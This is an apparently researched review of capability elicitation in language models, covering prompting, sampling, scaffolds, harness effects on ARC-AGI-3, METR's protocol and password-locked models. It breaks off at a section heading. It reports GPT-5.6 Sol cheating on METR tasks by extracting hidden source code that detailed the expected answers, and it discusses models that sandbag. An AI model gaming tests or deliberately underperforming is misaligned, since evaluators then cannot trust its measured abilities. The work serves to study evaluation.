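# Eliciting latent capabilities in language models, and whether results from games carry over to language

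## What a latent capability is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The same model can solve a problem or fail at it depending on how someone asks. Capability elicitation means finding the best performance a model can give on a task. Developers and government bodies need it when they test whether a model could help with something dangerous, such as a cyberattack, because a poor answer to a plain question may only mean that the tester asked badly. Researchers also study elicitation in games, where a computer can check every move, which raises the question of whether their results hold for tasks in ordinary language.

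A model's measured ability can depend on how the task is presented. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini, at low reasoning effort, in thirty games against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Counting a draw as half a win, the model scored 73.3% when the board was drawn in chess symbols and 95.0% when it was written in FEN, a one-line code that chess programs use for a position. The model, rules and opponent were the same both times. Thirty games is a small sample, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 22 points. Which score to report as o4-mini's chess ability depends on what one means by an ability.

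### Having a capability and showing it

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) knew of no rigorous account of capabilities, so they gave an informal one in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, which must not itself supply the skill. In their example of translating single words from French to English, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but cannot contain a French–English dictionary. If a suitable prompt exists but a developer or auditor does not know it, the capability is *hidden* from that party, even if someone else has found the prompt.

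The rule about reasonable prompts works well in extreme cases. A FEN string gives the position, plus a few details such as castling rights, and leaves the choice of move to the model, whereas a prompt that named the best move would give away the answer. Other cases depend on what the evaluator is trying to measure. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark built from chess games, gives a model only the list of moves so far, and the model has to work out where the pieces now stand. Replacing that list with a FEN string does this work for the model. That is fine when testing whether the model can choose a good move in a given position, but not when testing whether it can follow a game from its record, because the prompt then contains the answer.

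*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more formal definition, and it differs in a way that matters. Take a range of queries $Q$, a range of prompts $P$, and a score $m(q,p)$ for the model's response to query $q$ under prompt $p$. The capability is present if the average score

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(q,p)\,]$$

stays clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. Greenblatt and colleagues ask whether any one reasonable prompt works, whereas this definition averages over many. Chess skill that appears only under one unusual format would pass the first test and could fail the second. The averaging definition suits someone who wants to know what ordinary users will get. For an evaluator worried about misuse, the existence of one good prompt is what counts, since a determined user can look for it.

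*The Master Key Hypothesis* calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it. For elicitation, it is more useful to define a latent capability slightly more widely, as an ability a model has but does not show under the prompt or setting used so far. This includes abilities that show up only after a little further training, which Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately exclude from their definition of possessing a capability. However, the wider definition makes it harder to tell whether training has revealed a skill or taught it.

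A capability also differs from a propensity, which is what a model tends to do. A model may be able to write a convincing lie but almost never write one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that success at a task is, by itself, little evidence of when a system will attempt that task. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* likens capabilities to skills but acknowledges having no precise way to separate them from propensities. For example, if a chat model plays chess poorly because it treats the request as casual conversation, the poor play could reasonably be classed as a matter of either capability or propensity.

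### How evaluators draw a capability out

Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists methods including better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, and sampling several answers and keeping the best. Evaluators can also place the model inside a scaffold, a program that feeds it information and acts on its output. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

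Unlike these methods, fine-tuning changes the model itself, through further training that adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. In fine-tuning on demonstrations, the trainer supplies worked examples and the model becomes more likely to produce answers like them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Demonstrations require somebody who can do the task well, whereas reinforcement learning requires only a way to judge the result. But reinforcement learning can stall if the model never happens to make a good attempt, because there is then nothing to reinforce. For chess, the games of strong players can serve as demonstrations, and the result of each game can serve as the score.

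The kind of model matters too. A base model is trained only to continue text, while a chat model is trained further to follow instructions in conversation. The programmer and blogger Willison (2024) summarised experiments by another blogger, Dynomight, who suspected that presenting a chess game as a conversation leads to worse moves than having a model continue the game as text. Given a few examples and told to repeat the game so far before moving, the chat model GPT-4o played almost as well as the much older gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The older model continues text, but it is not a pure base model. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes it as instruction-tuned, meaning that it too was trained to follow instructions. The difference between the two models may therefore be due as much to the format of the request as to their training.

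### Why a test gives only a lower bound

A model has a capability if at least one reasonable prompt elicits it. A single success therefore shows that the capability exists, while failures rule out only the prompts that were tried. This is why Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do, but not upper bounds.

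Their main example comes from computer security. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. A later project, Naptime, put the same model in a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The elicitation gap is the difference between measured performance and the best that a reasonable further effort would reach. For the original test, that gap was at least 66 percentage points, which could not be determined from the original result alone.

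The lower bound can itself be too high. A model can succeed without the skill being tested, by guessing a multiple-choice answer or repeating a solution from its training data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, warns in its *autonomy evals guide* that evaluators can also overestimate a model's capability if they wrongly dismiss some failures as spurious. Even an accurate bound may hold only for tasks like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that scores 60% on a standard set of questions will probably score about the same on further questions from that set, but that real work does not come from a standard set.

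Evidence that a model lacks a capability can come from sources other than tests. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that knowing the architecture and training data of GPT-2, an early text model, is enough to conclude that it cannot process audio. Such an argument is rarely available for a skill that a model could plausibly have learned from text, such as chess. According to an OpenAI paper quoted by Willison, GPT-4's training data included games by players above a certain strength, so poor play by GPT-4 would be weak evidence that it had learned nothing about chess.

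Evaluators nevertheless want upper bounds, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it will not do. Redwood Research even defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on the scores particular models will achieve. This conflicts with Barnett and Thiergart less than it seems to, because an upper bound is possible if evaluators assume that the elicitation was good enough for the models and users in question. Redwood Research treats that assumption as a messy empirical question, while Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can yet verify it. They are most pessimistic about a model that deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, since it might later use abilities that its testers never found.

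A practical compromise is to limit the effort spent on elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets the target at the performance a motivated bad actor could reach with comparable prompting, fine-tuning or computing time. It acknowledges that further improvement is always possible and that how much effort to spend remains an open question. A negative result should therefore specify the methods and amount of work that failed to get the model past a given score. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that any capability claim should include the elicitation set-up, because without it the claim describes only a test configuration.

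Even so, a weak score sometimes means that the model cannot do the task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

### Measuring how much a method recovers

If the best achievable score were known, one could grade elicitation methods by how close they come to it. Performance gap recovered (PGR) does this:

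$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{elicited} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

Suppose a model scores 40 under a plain prompt, 55 under the method being tested, and 60 at its known ceiling. The PGR is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. The method has closed three quarters of the gap between the plain prompt and the ceiling, leaving an elicitation gap of 5 points. A PGR of 0 means the method did not change the score, and a negative PGR means it lowered the score.

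PGR is hard to calculate for an ordinary model because nobody knows the ceiling. Greenblatt and colleagues get around this by training password-locked models, which show a skill only when a password is in the prompt, and using the score with the password as the ceiling. Other studies have to use the best result anyone has obtained, so every earlier PGR shrinks if someone later finds a better method. PGR is also sensitive to noise when the ceiling is close to the baseline. If the baseline is 40 and the ceiling is 42, one point of noise in the elicited score changes the PGR by 0.5, so it helps to read the raw scores alongside it.

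### What games add

Games avoid several of these problems. Their rules are exact, so a program can check whether a move is legal and who won without a human grader. *Chess-World-Model* adds that chess has no chance events and no hidden information about the board, so a model that loses track of the position has failed to follow the moves. Difficulty is also adjustable. Kolasani and colleagues used the chess engine Dragon 1, which has 25 skill levels, and estimate that the lowest level has a rating of about 250 and each further level adds 125 points. Long games also soon reach positions that are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

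The other advantage is that engines play far better than people and can judge single moves. Regret is how much worse a chosen move is than the best move, as judged by a strong engine. If $V(a)$ is the engine's value for the position after move $a$, and $a^*$ is the best move, then

$$\text{regret}(a) = V(a^*) - V(a)$$

A regret of zero means the model found the best move or one equally good. Regret can show differences that wins and losses don't, because a model can lose every game and still choose better moves than it did before.

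Kolasani and colleagues also measure regret, though they don't use the word. They start from the values that the engine Stockfish gives to positions, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). They convert a value $c$ into an estimated chance of winning, which simplifies to $100/(1+e^{-0.00368c})$ percent, and record how far that chance falls after each move. A fall of 30 points or more is a blunder. Because of the conversion, the same loss in centipawns counts for less when a player is far ahead. A move that takes a level position to three pawns down lowers the chance by about 25 points, while a move that cuts a nine-pawn lead to six lowers it by only about 6. Stockfish's values also depend on its settings, so regrets from two studies are comparable only if the settings match.

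For whole games the usual measure is Elo, a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. If player A has rating $R_a$ and player B has rating $R_b$, the expected score of A, with a draw counting as half, is

$$E_a = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A 400-point lead makes the exponent −1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. To rate a model, Kolasani and colleagues hold the engine's ratings fixed and find the rating at which the model's expected total equals its actual total. Their method also gives an error margin, which is wide for short matches. After thirty games between equals, the rating is uncertain by roughly 124 points in either direction, so a 50-point improvement from an elicitation method would be undetectable in a match of that length.

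### What "transfer" can mean

A clean measurement in a game is of limited interest if we can learn nothing about language from it. Whether a result transfers, or carries over from one domain to another, is really four questions that need different experiments, though they are often treated as one.

1. Does an elicitation *method* that works in a game also work in language? Suppose that a few worked examples in the prompt improve a model's chess. One would have to try the same technique on, say, legal summaries and compare how much of the gap it recovers in each. AISI gives some reason for doubt, since it finds that current methods often transfer poorly across models and tasks.
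2. Do game *scores* predict language scores? Here one tests many models on both and checks whether the rankings agree. Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between their chess scores and scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. Programming also has answers that a machine can check, so the result says less about essays or advice.
3. Does *training* on games improve language tasks? This requires testing the same model before and after the training, with a comparison model that trained on something else. A correlation between scores cannot settle it, because larger models may be better at both chess and programming without either skill feeding the other.
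4. Does *conduct* in games match conduct in conversation? A model that betrays its allies in a strategy game may or may not mislead a user who asks for help.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A prompting technique could work for both chess and writing even if chess scores did not predict writing ability. The technique could also work for both even if training on chess improved only chess.

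The question about conduct also differs because it concerns propensity, where the lower-bound argument helps little. One lie in a bluffing game shows that the model can lie, but not how often it would lie to a user, and the game's rules may have rewarded lying. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the field lacked even theoretical approaches for measuring propensities. An experimenter can still count how often different models deceive in a game and in conversation, and check whether the models that deceive more in the game also deceive more in conversation.

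## Eliciting with prompts, repeated sampling and scaffolds

Evaluators usually begin with methods that don't change a model's weights. These methods need no training run, and they work on models that a company offers only through its own servers. Evaluators can change the prompt, the number of attempts, or how a surrounding program uses the model's output.

### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

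One of the oldest methods is to put a few solved problems before the new one. The model tends to continue the pattern, so the examples show it both the task and the answer format the grader expects. Base models need examples most because they haven't been trained to follow instructions. In 2024, METR ran the base version of GPT-4 in a scaffold and included a short demonstration of the expected behaviour in the prompt. Examples can fail if they differ from the test questions or take up space the model needs for the problem. They can also supply the skill being tested, like the French–English dictionary in Greenblatt and colleagues' example.

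Relevant practice can even lower a score. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had agents (models that act step by step through a scaffold) play seven tutorial mazes before a target maze. The tutorials lowered the scores of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at both reasoning settings tested. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, they helped at one setting and had small, mixed effects at a higher one. Tutorials are only loosely comparable to solved examples, but GPT-5.5 evidently had useful experience available and did worse with it.

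To elicit step-by-step reasoning, the evaluator asks the model to show its working before the answer, or switches on a "thinking" mode in which the model writes out its reasoning first. The model reads its earlier steps as it writes the next one, so it can solve a hard problem in pieces. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, ran the Qwen 3 models with and without this mode. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the largest model's accuracy was 65.2% without thinking and 81.8% with it. These figures cover 388 and 275 questions respectively, so the comparison is not exact. On SimpleQA, which asks for facts, the same model's accuracy was about 4% in both modes. Reasoning probably can't help much when the model never stored the fact.

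Long reasoning also uses many tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. One typical failure METR lists is an agent that checks each step so carefully that it uses up its token budget before finishing the task.

### Repeated sampling

A program normally picks each token partly at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often, so one prompt can yield many different answers. An evaluator can draw several and count the problem as solved if any of them is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate, so the usual approach is to draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute

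$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and the numerator is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 5. Of the 252 ways to choose five answers, 56 contain no correct one, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

This estimator is unbiased. If the model's true chance of a correct answer is p, any k independent answers are all wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$, and averaging over all groups of k doesn't change that expected value. Substituting the observed success rate for p gives $1-(1-c/n)^k$, which is 0.67 here and is too low on average for k above 1.

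In the example, somebody who picks one of the five answers blindly will be right only 20% of the time. The 78% applies to a person or program that recognises a correct answer whenever one appears. When k is large, pass@k can be high without any skill. Random guessing on questions with four options gives a pass@10 of about 94%. Rodionov cites earlier work by Brown and colleagues to the same effect, that more samples raise the share of problems with at least one correct candidate but that somebody still has to identify it.

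If the candidates are computer programs or cyberattacks, one can choose among them by running each to see whether it works. A majority vote needs no checker, but it fails when the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right. Another model can also rate the candidates, though it adds its own errors. METR's most elaborate agent in 2024 generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one rated highest by a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings.

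The number to report therefore depends on who will use the answers. Pass@k roughly measures what an attacker can achieve if they can see whether an exploit worked and lose little by failing. For medical questions, where a patient with five conflicting answers can't tell which is right, the evaluator should report accuracy after selection.

### Changing the wording

Faghih and colleagues reworded each question instead of repeatedly sampling answers to the same wording, and they removed the randomness from the answers. They tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and automatic filters discarded those that stayed too close to the original or changed its meaning. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs of original and reworded questions and agreed with the filters in 92–98% of cases, depending on the question set.

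For each model they then calculated an average accuracy over all wordings, a reliable accuracy (the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording) and a latent accuracy (the share it got right in at least one). GPT-4.1 scored 76.3% on the original TruthfulQA questions. Its average accuracy was 73.7%, its reliable accuracy 58.5% and its latent accuracy 85.7%. The original score was therefore a fair estimate of average accuracy, but it was a poor guide to whether the model would answer a particular question correctly when a user phrased it differently.

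Latent accuracy resembles pass@k, with rewordings in place of samples. Both count a lucky answer in full, and extra attempts can raise the score but never lower it. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing a capability is stricter because it requires one prompt that works across the whole task, whereas latent accuracy allows a different wording to succeed on each question. Faghih and colleagues treat latent accuracy as an approximate upper bound on what the model knows, but untried wordings might have produced more correct answers.

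They also tried to make the hidden knowledge usable by having the model reword each question before answering. On a subset of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, though GPT-4.1 gained only 2.4 points and GPT-4o lost 2.5. Some of what looks like recovered knowledge is probably a greater willingness to guess. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 9.2% correct to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far fewer questions. Among the questions it attempted, the share it got right fell from about 19% to 15%.

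The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may answer more consistently. The Qwen 3 results hint at this, since thinking narrowed the gap between reliable and latent accuracy on TruthfulQA from 31 points to 18 in the largest model.

### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to text can test some of its knowledge without asking it a question. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (October 2026) compared this method with asking questions on grammar in 101 languages. Their test consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one inflection, such as an English pair in which a points system either "acts" or "act" as a guide.

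In the probability test, the model is right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. In the question test, it reads both sentences and replies with the number of the correct one. Guessing gives 50% on either test. Chen and Jumelet tested the largest chat model from each of six families, and these averaged 78.3% on the probability test and 69.6% on the question test. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 79.2% and 57.3%. Someone who used only the question test would conclude that Llama knew little about subject-verb agreement, when its main trouble was with the format of the test.

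Probabilities do not always give the higher score, however. Gemma 4 scored 82.3% when asked and 76.1% by probability. An evaluator who wants a lower bound should run both tests and take the better result for each model. The probability test also depends on context. A short opening sentence in the language under test, naming that language, raised the average from 78.3% to 80.6%.

The study covers only one type of grammar. Chen and Jumelet also switched thinking off, so some of the gap might close if the models could reason before replying. A practical limit is that many companies do not let outsiders see the probability their model assigns to a given sentence.

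### Tools and scaffolds

To give a model a tool, the evaluator describes a command in the prompt. The model writes the command, and a program runs it and returns the result as text. A scaffold repeats this until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out. The scaffold also controls how much of the history the model sees at each turn.

An agent with access to a tool may not use it well. METR's list of failures includes agents that attempt arithmetic or logic when they could write code, and agents that stick to one tool where another would work better. The scaffold can also cause failures, for example by cutting off the end of the task instructions. In METR's 2024 tests, two public agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's own simple scaffold running the same model.

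Small changes to a scaffold can affect performance. Rodionov changed a single instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal and no advice about the task. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover, scores rose by between 1.4 and 7.3 points across four combinations of model and reasoning setting. On a test of command-line work, the effects were small and mixed. The runs with better game scores also used more computation, and Rodionov could not separate its effect from that of the instruction.

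A follow-up moved one decision, when to restart a game, from the agent to the script. The agent's instructions already contained the rule that the script followed, but the agent had not applied it reliably. The change closed roughly 34–60% of the remaining gap to an agent that Rodionov had designed specially for these games.

A scaffold can also contain the solution, which testing on unfamiliar tasks can reveal. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the skill behind the first score presumably came from the people who wrote the harness.

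### How large the gains have been

In 2024, METR tried to separate the effect of a developer's training from that of later work on prompts and scaffolds. It used 195 tasks in programming, computer security, machine learning and question answering. With the same simple scaffold, the base version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. METR then added better tools, revised prompts and the reward model, which raised the result to 38%. The 30% and 38% figures were each uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. OpenAI's further training of the base model made about as much difference as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

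METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's ability dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent. METR was right to be tentative, because it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so that model's 5% was probably too low, and it had left out several obvious techniques for the later versions. The models are also now old, and results on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 make the conclusion look too strong as a general rule.

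Comparing a gain with the step between two models is an informal version of the compute-equivalent gain, a measure from Davidson and colleagues (2023). It is how many times more computing power a developer would have had to use in training to get the same improvement without the new technique. The estimate of 5 to 20 times that AISI quotes comes from their paper.

Expressing gains as equivalent training compute makes very different techniques comparable, but the result depends heavily on the test. Suppose a better prompt adds 9 points to a score. If each doubling of training compute adds 3 points on that test, the prompt is worth three doublings, or 8 times the compute. If each doubling adds only 1 point, the same gain is worth nine doublings, or 512 times the compute. A factor measured on one set of tasks is therefore weak evidence of the factor on another.

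### Running an elicitation experiment

With so many things to adjust, an evaluator could try variations until one happened to score well. To guard against this, AISI's protocol has researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They must also keep test material out of whatever they use to tune the model, and report failed as well as successful attempts. The baseline would normally be the same model with a plain prompt and a simple scaffold. If the new method uses more samples or tokens, the baseline should get them too. Otherwise, the comparison won't show whether a higher score came from better elicitation or from the extra samples or tokens.

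In the next stage, as METR's guidelines describe it, evaluators divide the tasks into a development set, on which they may adjust anything, and a test set, which they don't use until the end. They run the model on the development tasks, read the transcripts and sort the failures by how easy they would be to fix.

Some failures are spurious, such as when the model refuses for ethical reasons, the model waits for a human to confirm a step, or the scoring program crashes. A small fix would remove these problems on almost any task. Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, seem to be real limits with no obvious remedy. Others fall in between, because a fix that helps on one task could hurt on another. For example, an agent corrected for giving up too early might waste its budget on hopeless plans.

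The evaluators work on the development set until they have dealt with every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, with the five most important. Then they score the model on the test set. They may still correct spurious failures there, either by fixing and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success, but they leave real failures as they are. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that they fitted the scaffold to particular tasks.

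METR allows evaluators to count some failed runs as successes because the aim is to estimate what a model could do after moderate further work, without doing all of that work. The final score therefore depends partly on judgement. METR's safeguards include a written explanation of each failure, review of the transcripts by a third party, and a later attempt by another team to beat the result. Evaluators can also try the procedure on a password-locked model, where the right answer is known. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, which it described as reasoned guesses.

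How much effort evaluators should put into elicitation depends on whom they are worried about. AISI notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, so a result for a lone amateur may not hold for a well-funded group.

### One model and two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a score can still depend on the scaffold. Each game presents grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the controls do or how to win. The score rewards finishing levels in few moves. Under the rule that *Schema* (2026) sets out, each completed level $l$ earns a credit $e_l = \min(1.15, (h_l/a_l)^2)$, where $h_l$ is the number of actions in the human baseline and $a_l$ is the agent's number. If the agent completes the first $k$ of a game's $L$ levels, its score works out as

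$$\text{score} = \frac{2}{L(L+1)}\,\min\left(\frac{k(k+1)}{2},\; \sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,e_l\right)$$

The first term in the brackets is a cap, so extra credit for speed cannot make up for levels the agent never finished. Later levels carry more weight, and an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level gets a quarter of the credit for it. In a game of three levels, an agent that matches the baseline on the first, takes twice as many actions on the second and never finishes the third scores (1 + 2 × 0.25)/6, or 25%.

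In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The best scores in its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, but those two runs used different reasoning settings. When the settings match, the gap between the harnesses ranges from about 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort.

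| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so differences of a point or two within a column mean little. The difference between the columns is far larger, and extra spending doesn't explain it, since at maximum effort the Standard run cost about $26,000 and the Provider Adapter run about $17,000.

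The harnesses differ in what they keep from earlier turns. The Standard harness keeps a text record of the model's observations and visible replies. It discards the model's private reasoning after each move and drops the oldest turns when the record gets too long. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and replaces old turns with a summary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the same two changes raised the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra showed an effect in the same direction.

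Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tested why memory matters so much. In short artificial episodes, a model received a fact early and needed it later to choose among ten options. With the full history, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose correctly in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped old turns, the model still chose correctly in all 200 if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 if it could not, which is close to the rate for guessing. In ARC-AGI-3, a player who forgets a rule can rediscover it only by making more moves, which lowers the score.

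Lencevicius also measured how much of the gap between the two harnesses each change closes, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The Provider Adapter harness scored 63 points higher than the Standard harness. If the higher score is treated as the ceiling, the share of the gap that each change closes is a performance gap recovered. Replacing dropped turns with summaries, while keeping the Standard harness's invitation to take notes, recovered 86%. Summaries without the invitation recovered 43%, and also preserving the private reasoning recovered the rest. These shares are rough because each configuration was run only once per game, but they suggest that a model can get much of the benefit from a good summary and its own notes.

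Both of Astra's scores measure the model together with a harness. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark does not specify how to display the game, manage memory, provide tools or allocate calls to the model. The Standard harness makes these choices the same way for every model, so Astra's 62.7% is the score to compare with other models' Standard scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should have been compared with Astra's 62.7%.

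The higher figure is the better lower bound on what Astra can do, because the weights are the same and the Provider Adapter harness gives the model no rules or solutions, only a better record of what it has already seen and thought. According to TNW, any developer can switch on these features. Testing Astra only with the Standard harness would have left an elicitation gap of at least 37 points.

ARC Prize still has a reasonable case for keeping the Standard score. It wants to know whether a model can decide what to write down, and it believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. If managing one's own notes is part of the ability being tested, the Provider Adapter harness does part of the task for the model, much as a FEN string does by supplying the position to a model that is supposed to follow a chess game from its moves. In that case,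 the 99.9% is the score of Astra combined with OpenAI's system for managing its memory. OpenAI replies that it trains and deploys its models with that system, so a test without it measures performance under conditions that few users will encounter.

### When the scoring rule changes the result

Evaluators can also get very different results from the same model on the same tasks, depending on what they count as success. METR (2026) encountered this in June with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

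When METR counted the attempts at cheating as failures, as it usually does, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. That interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

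A run where the model cheats is poor evidence about whether it could have solved the task properly. Scoring it as a failure may understate the model's software skill, and scoring it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR believes the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might have produced more usable attempts. METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on OpenAI's results from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

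## Eliciting by fine-tuning

A better prompt or scaffold helps only if somebody thinks of it. Fine-tuning a model on the task under test automates part of that search, and it can work even if nobody knows whether the model failed because it misread the format, refused or did something else wrong. Anyone can also fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so testing such a model only with prompts leaves out a method available to its users. Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that major AI developers planned to use fine-tuning in their tests for dangerous capabilities.

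Training can mislead an evaluator by teaching the model a new skill or by failing to bring out one it already had. Greenblatt and colleagues studied the second problem in experiments with password-locked models.

### What demonstrations and rewards require

A model can learn from demonstrations without first producing a good attempt of its own. But it also learns to copy the demonstrator's mistakes, so weak demonstrations can keep its score below what it could otherwise reach. If the skill exceeds any human's, people may be unable to write good enough demonstrations.

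The simplest version of reinforcement learning that Greenblatt and colleagues used is expert iteration. In each round, the model makes one attempt at each of 640 problems. A program keeps the best 64 attempts, breaking ties at random, and the model trains on those as if they were demonstrations. If 20 of the 640 attempts are correct, all 20 go into the training set, so 31% of the training answers are correct, compared with 3% of the attempts. The model should then succeed more often in the next round, which gives it better answers to train on.

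None of this can start until the model succeeds at least once. In 640 attempts, the chance of that is 47% if the model succeeds once in a thousand tries on average, but only 0.6% if it succeeds once in a hundred thousand. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a related pattern in models that handle images as well as text. Stronger models gained more from reinforcement learning, while weak ones benefited from training on demonstrations first, because the rewards for their own attempts varied too little for them to learn much.

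*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on demonstrations and reinforcement learning can each either elicit existing capabilities or teach new ones. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, and reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its original behaviour may only amplify what it already does.

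### How the password-locked experiments worked

Greenblatt and colleagues made their password-locked models in three steps. They first trained a capable open model to do the task as well as possible, which gave them the strong model. For the weak model, they took a much less capable one, in most tasks Pythia-1B, and trained it to imitate the strong model, so that it made real attempts but usually failed. Then they trained a fresh copy of the capable open model on answers from both. If $x$ is a problem and $y$ an answer, the training data were

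$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\,y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd}+x+\text{pwd},\;y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

where $\pi^{\text{weak}}$ and $\pi^{\text{strong}}$ are the weak and strong models. A problem on its own was paired with the weak model's answer, and a problem with the password before and after it was paired with the strong model's answer. The usual password was an ordinary sentence asking the reader to take care with a special problem. Most of the examples with weak answers included a wrong password, presumably so that the model would not respond to just any extra sentence.

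With the password, the locked model scores near the strong model's level (the ceiling), and without it, near the weak model's level (the baseline). Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to unlock the model by fine-tuning it without the password on problems they had kept out of the locking data.

They did this for four main tasks: writing computer programs (3,837 problems), mathematics (12,500), explaining the mistake in a faulty program (3,726), and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects (15,439). In a fifth, toy task, very small models applied a chain of simple functions to four numbers. Scoring was least reliable for the explanations of mistakes, which counted as correct if their similarity to a reference explanation, measured automatically, was high enough.

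### How much demonstrations recovered

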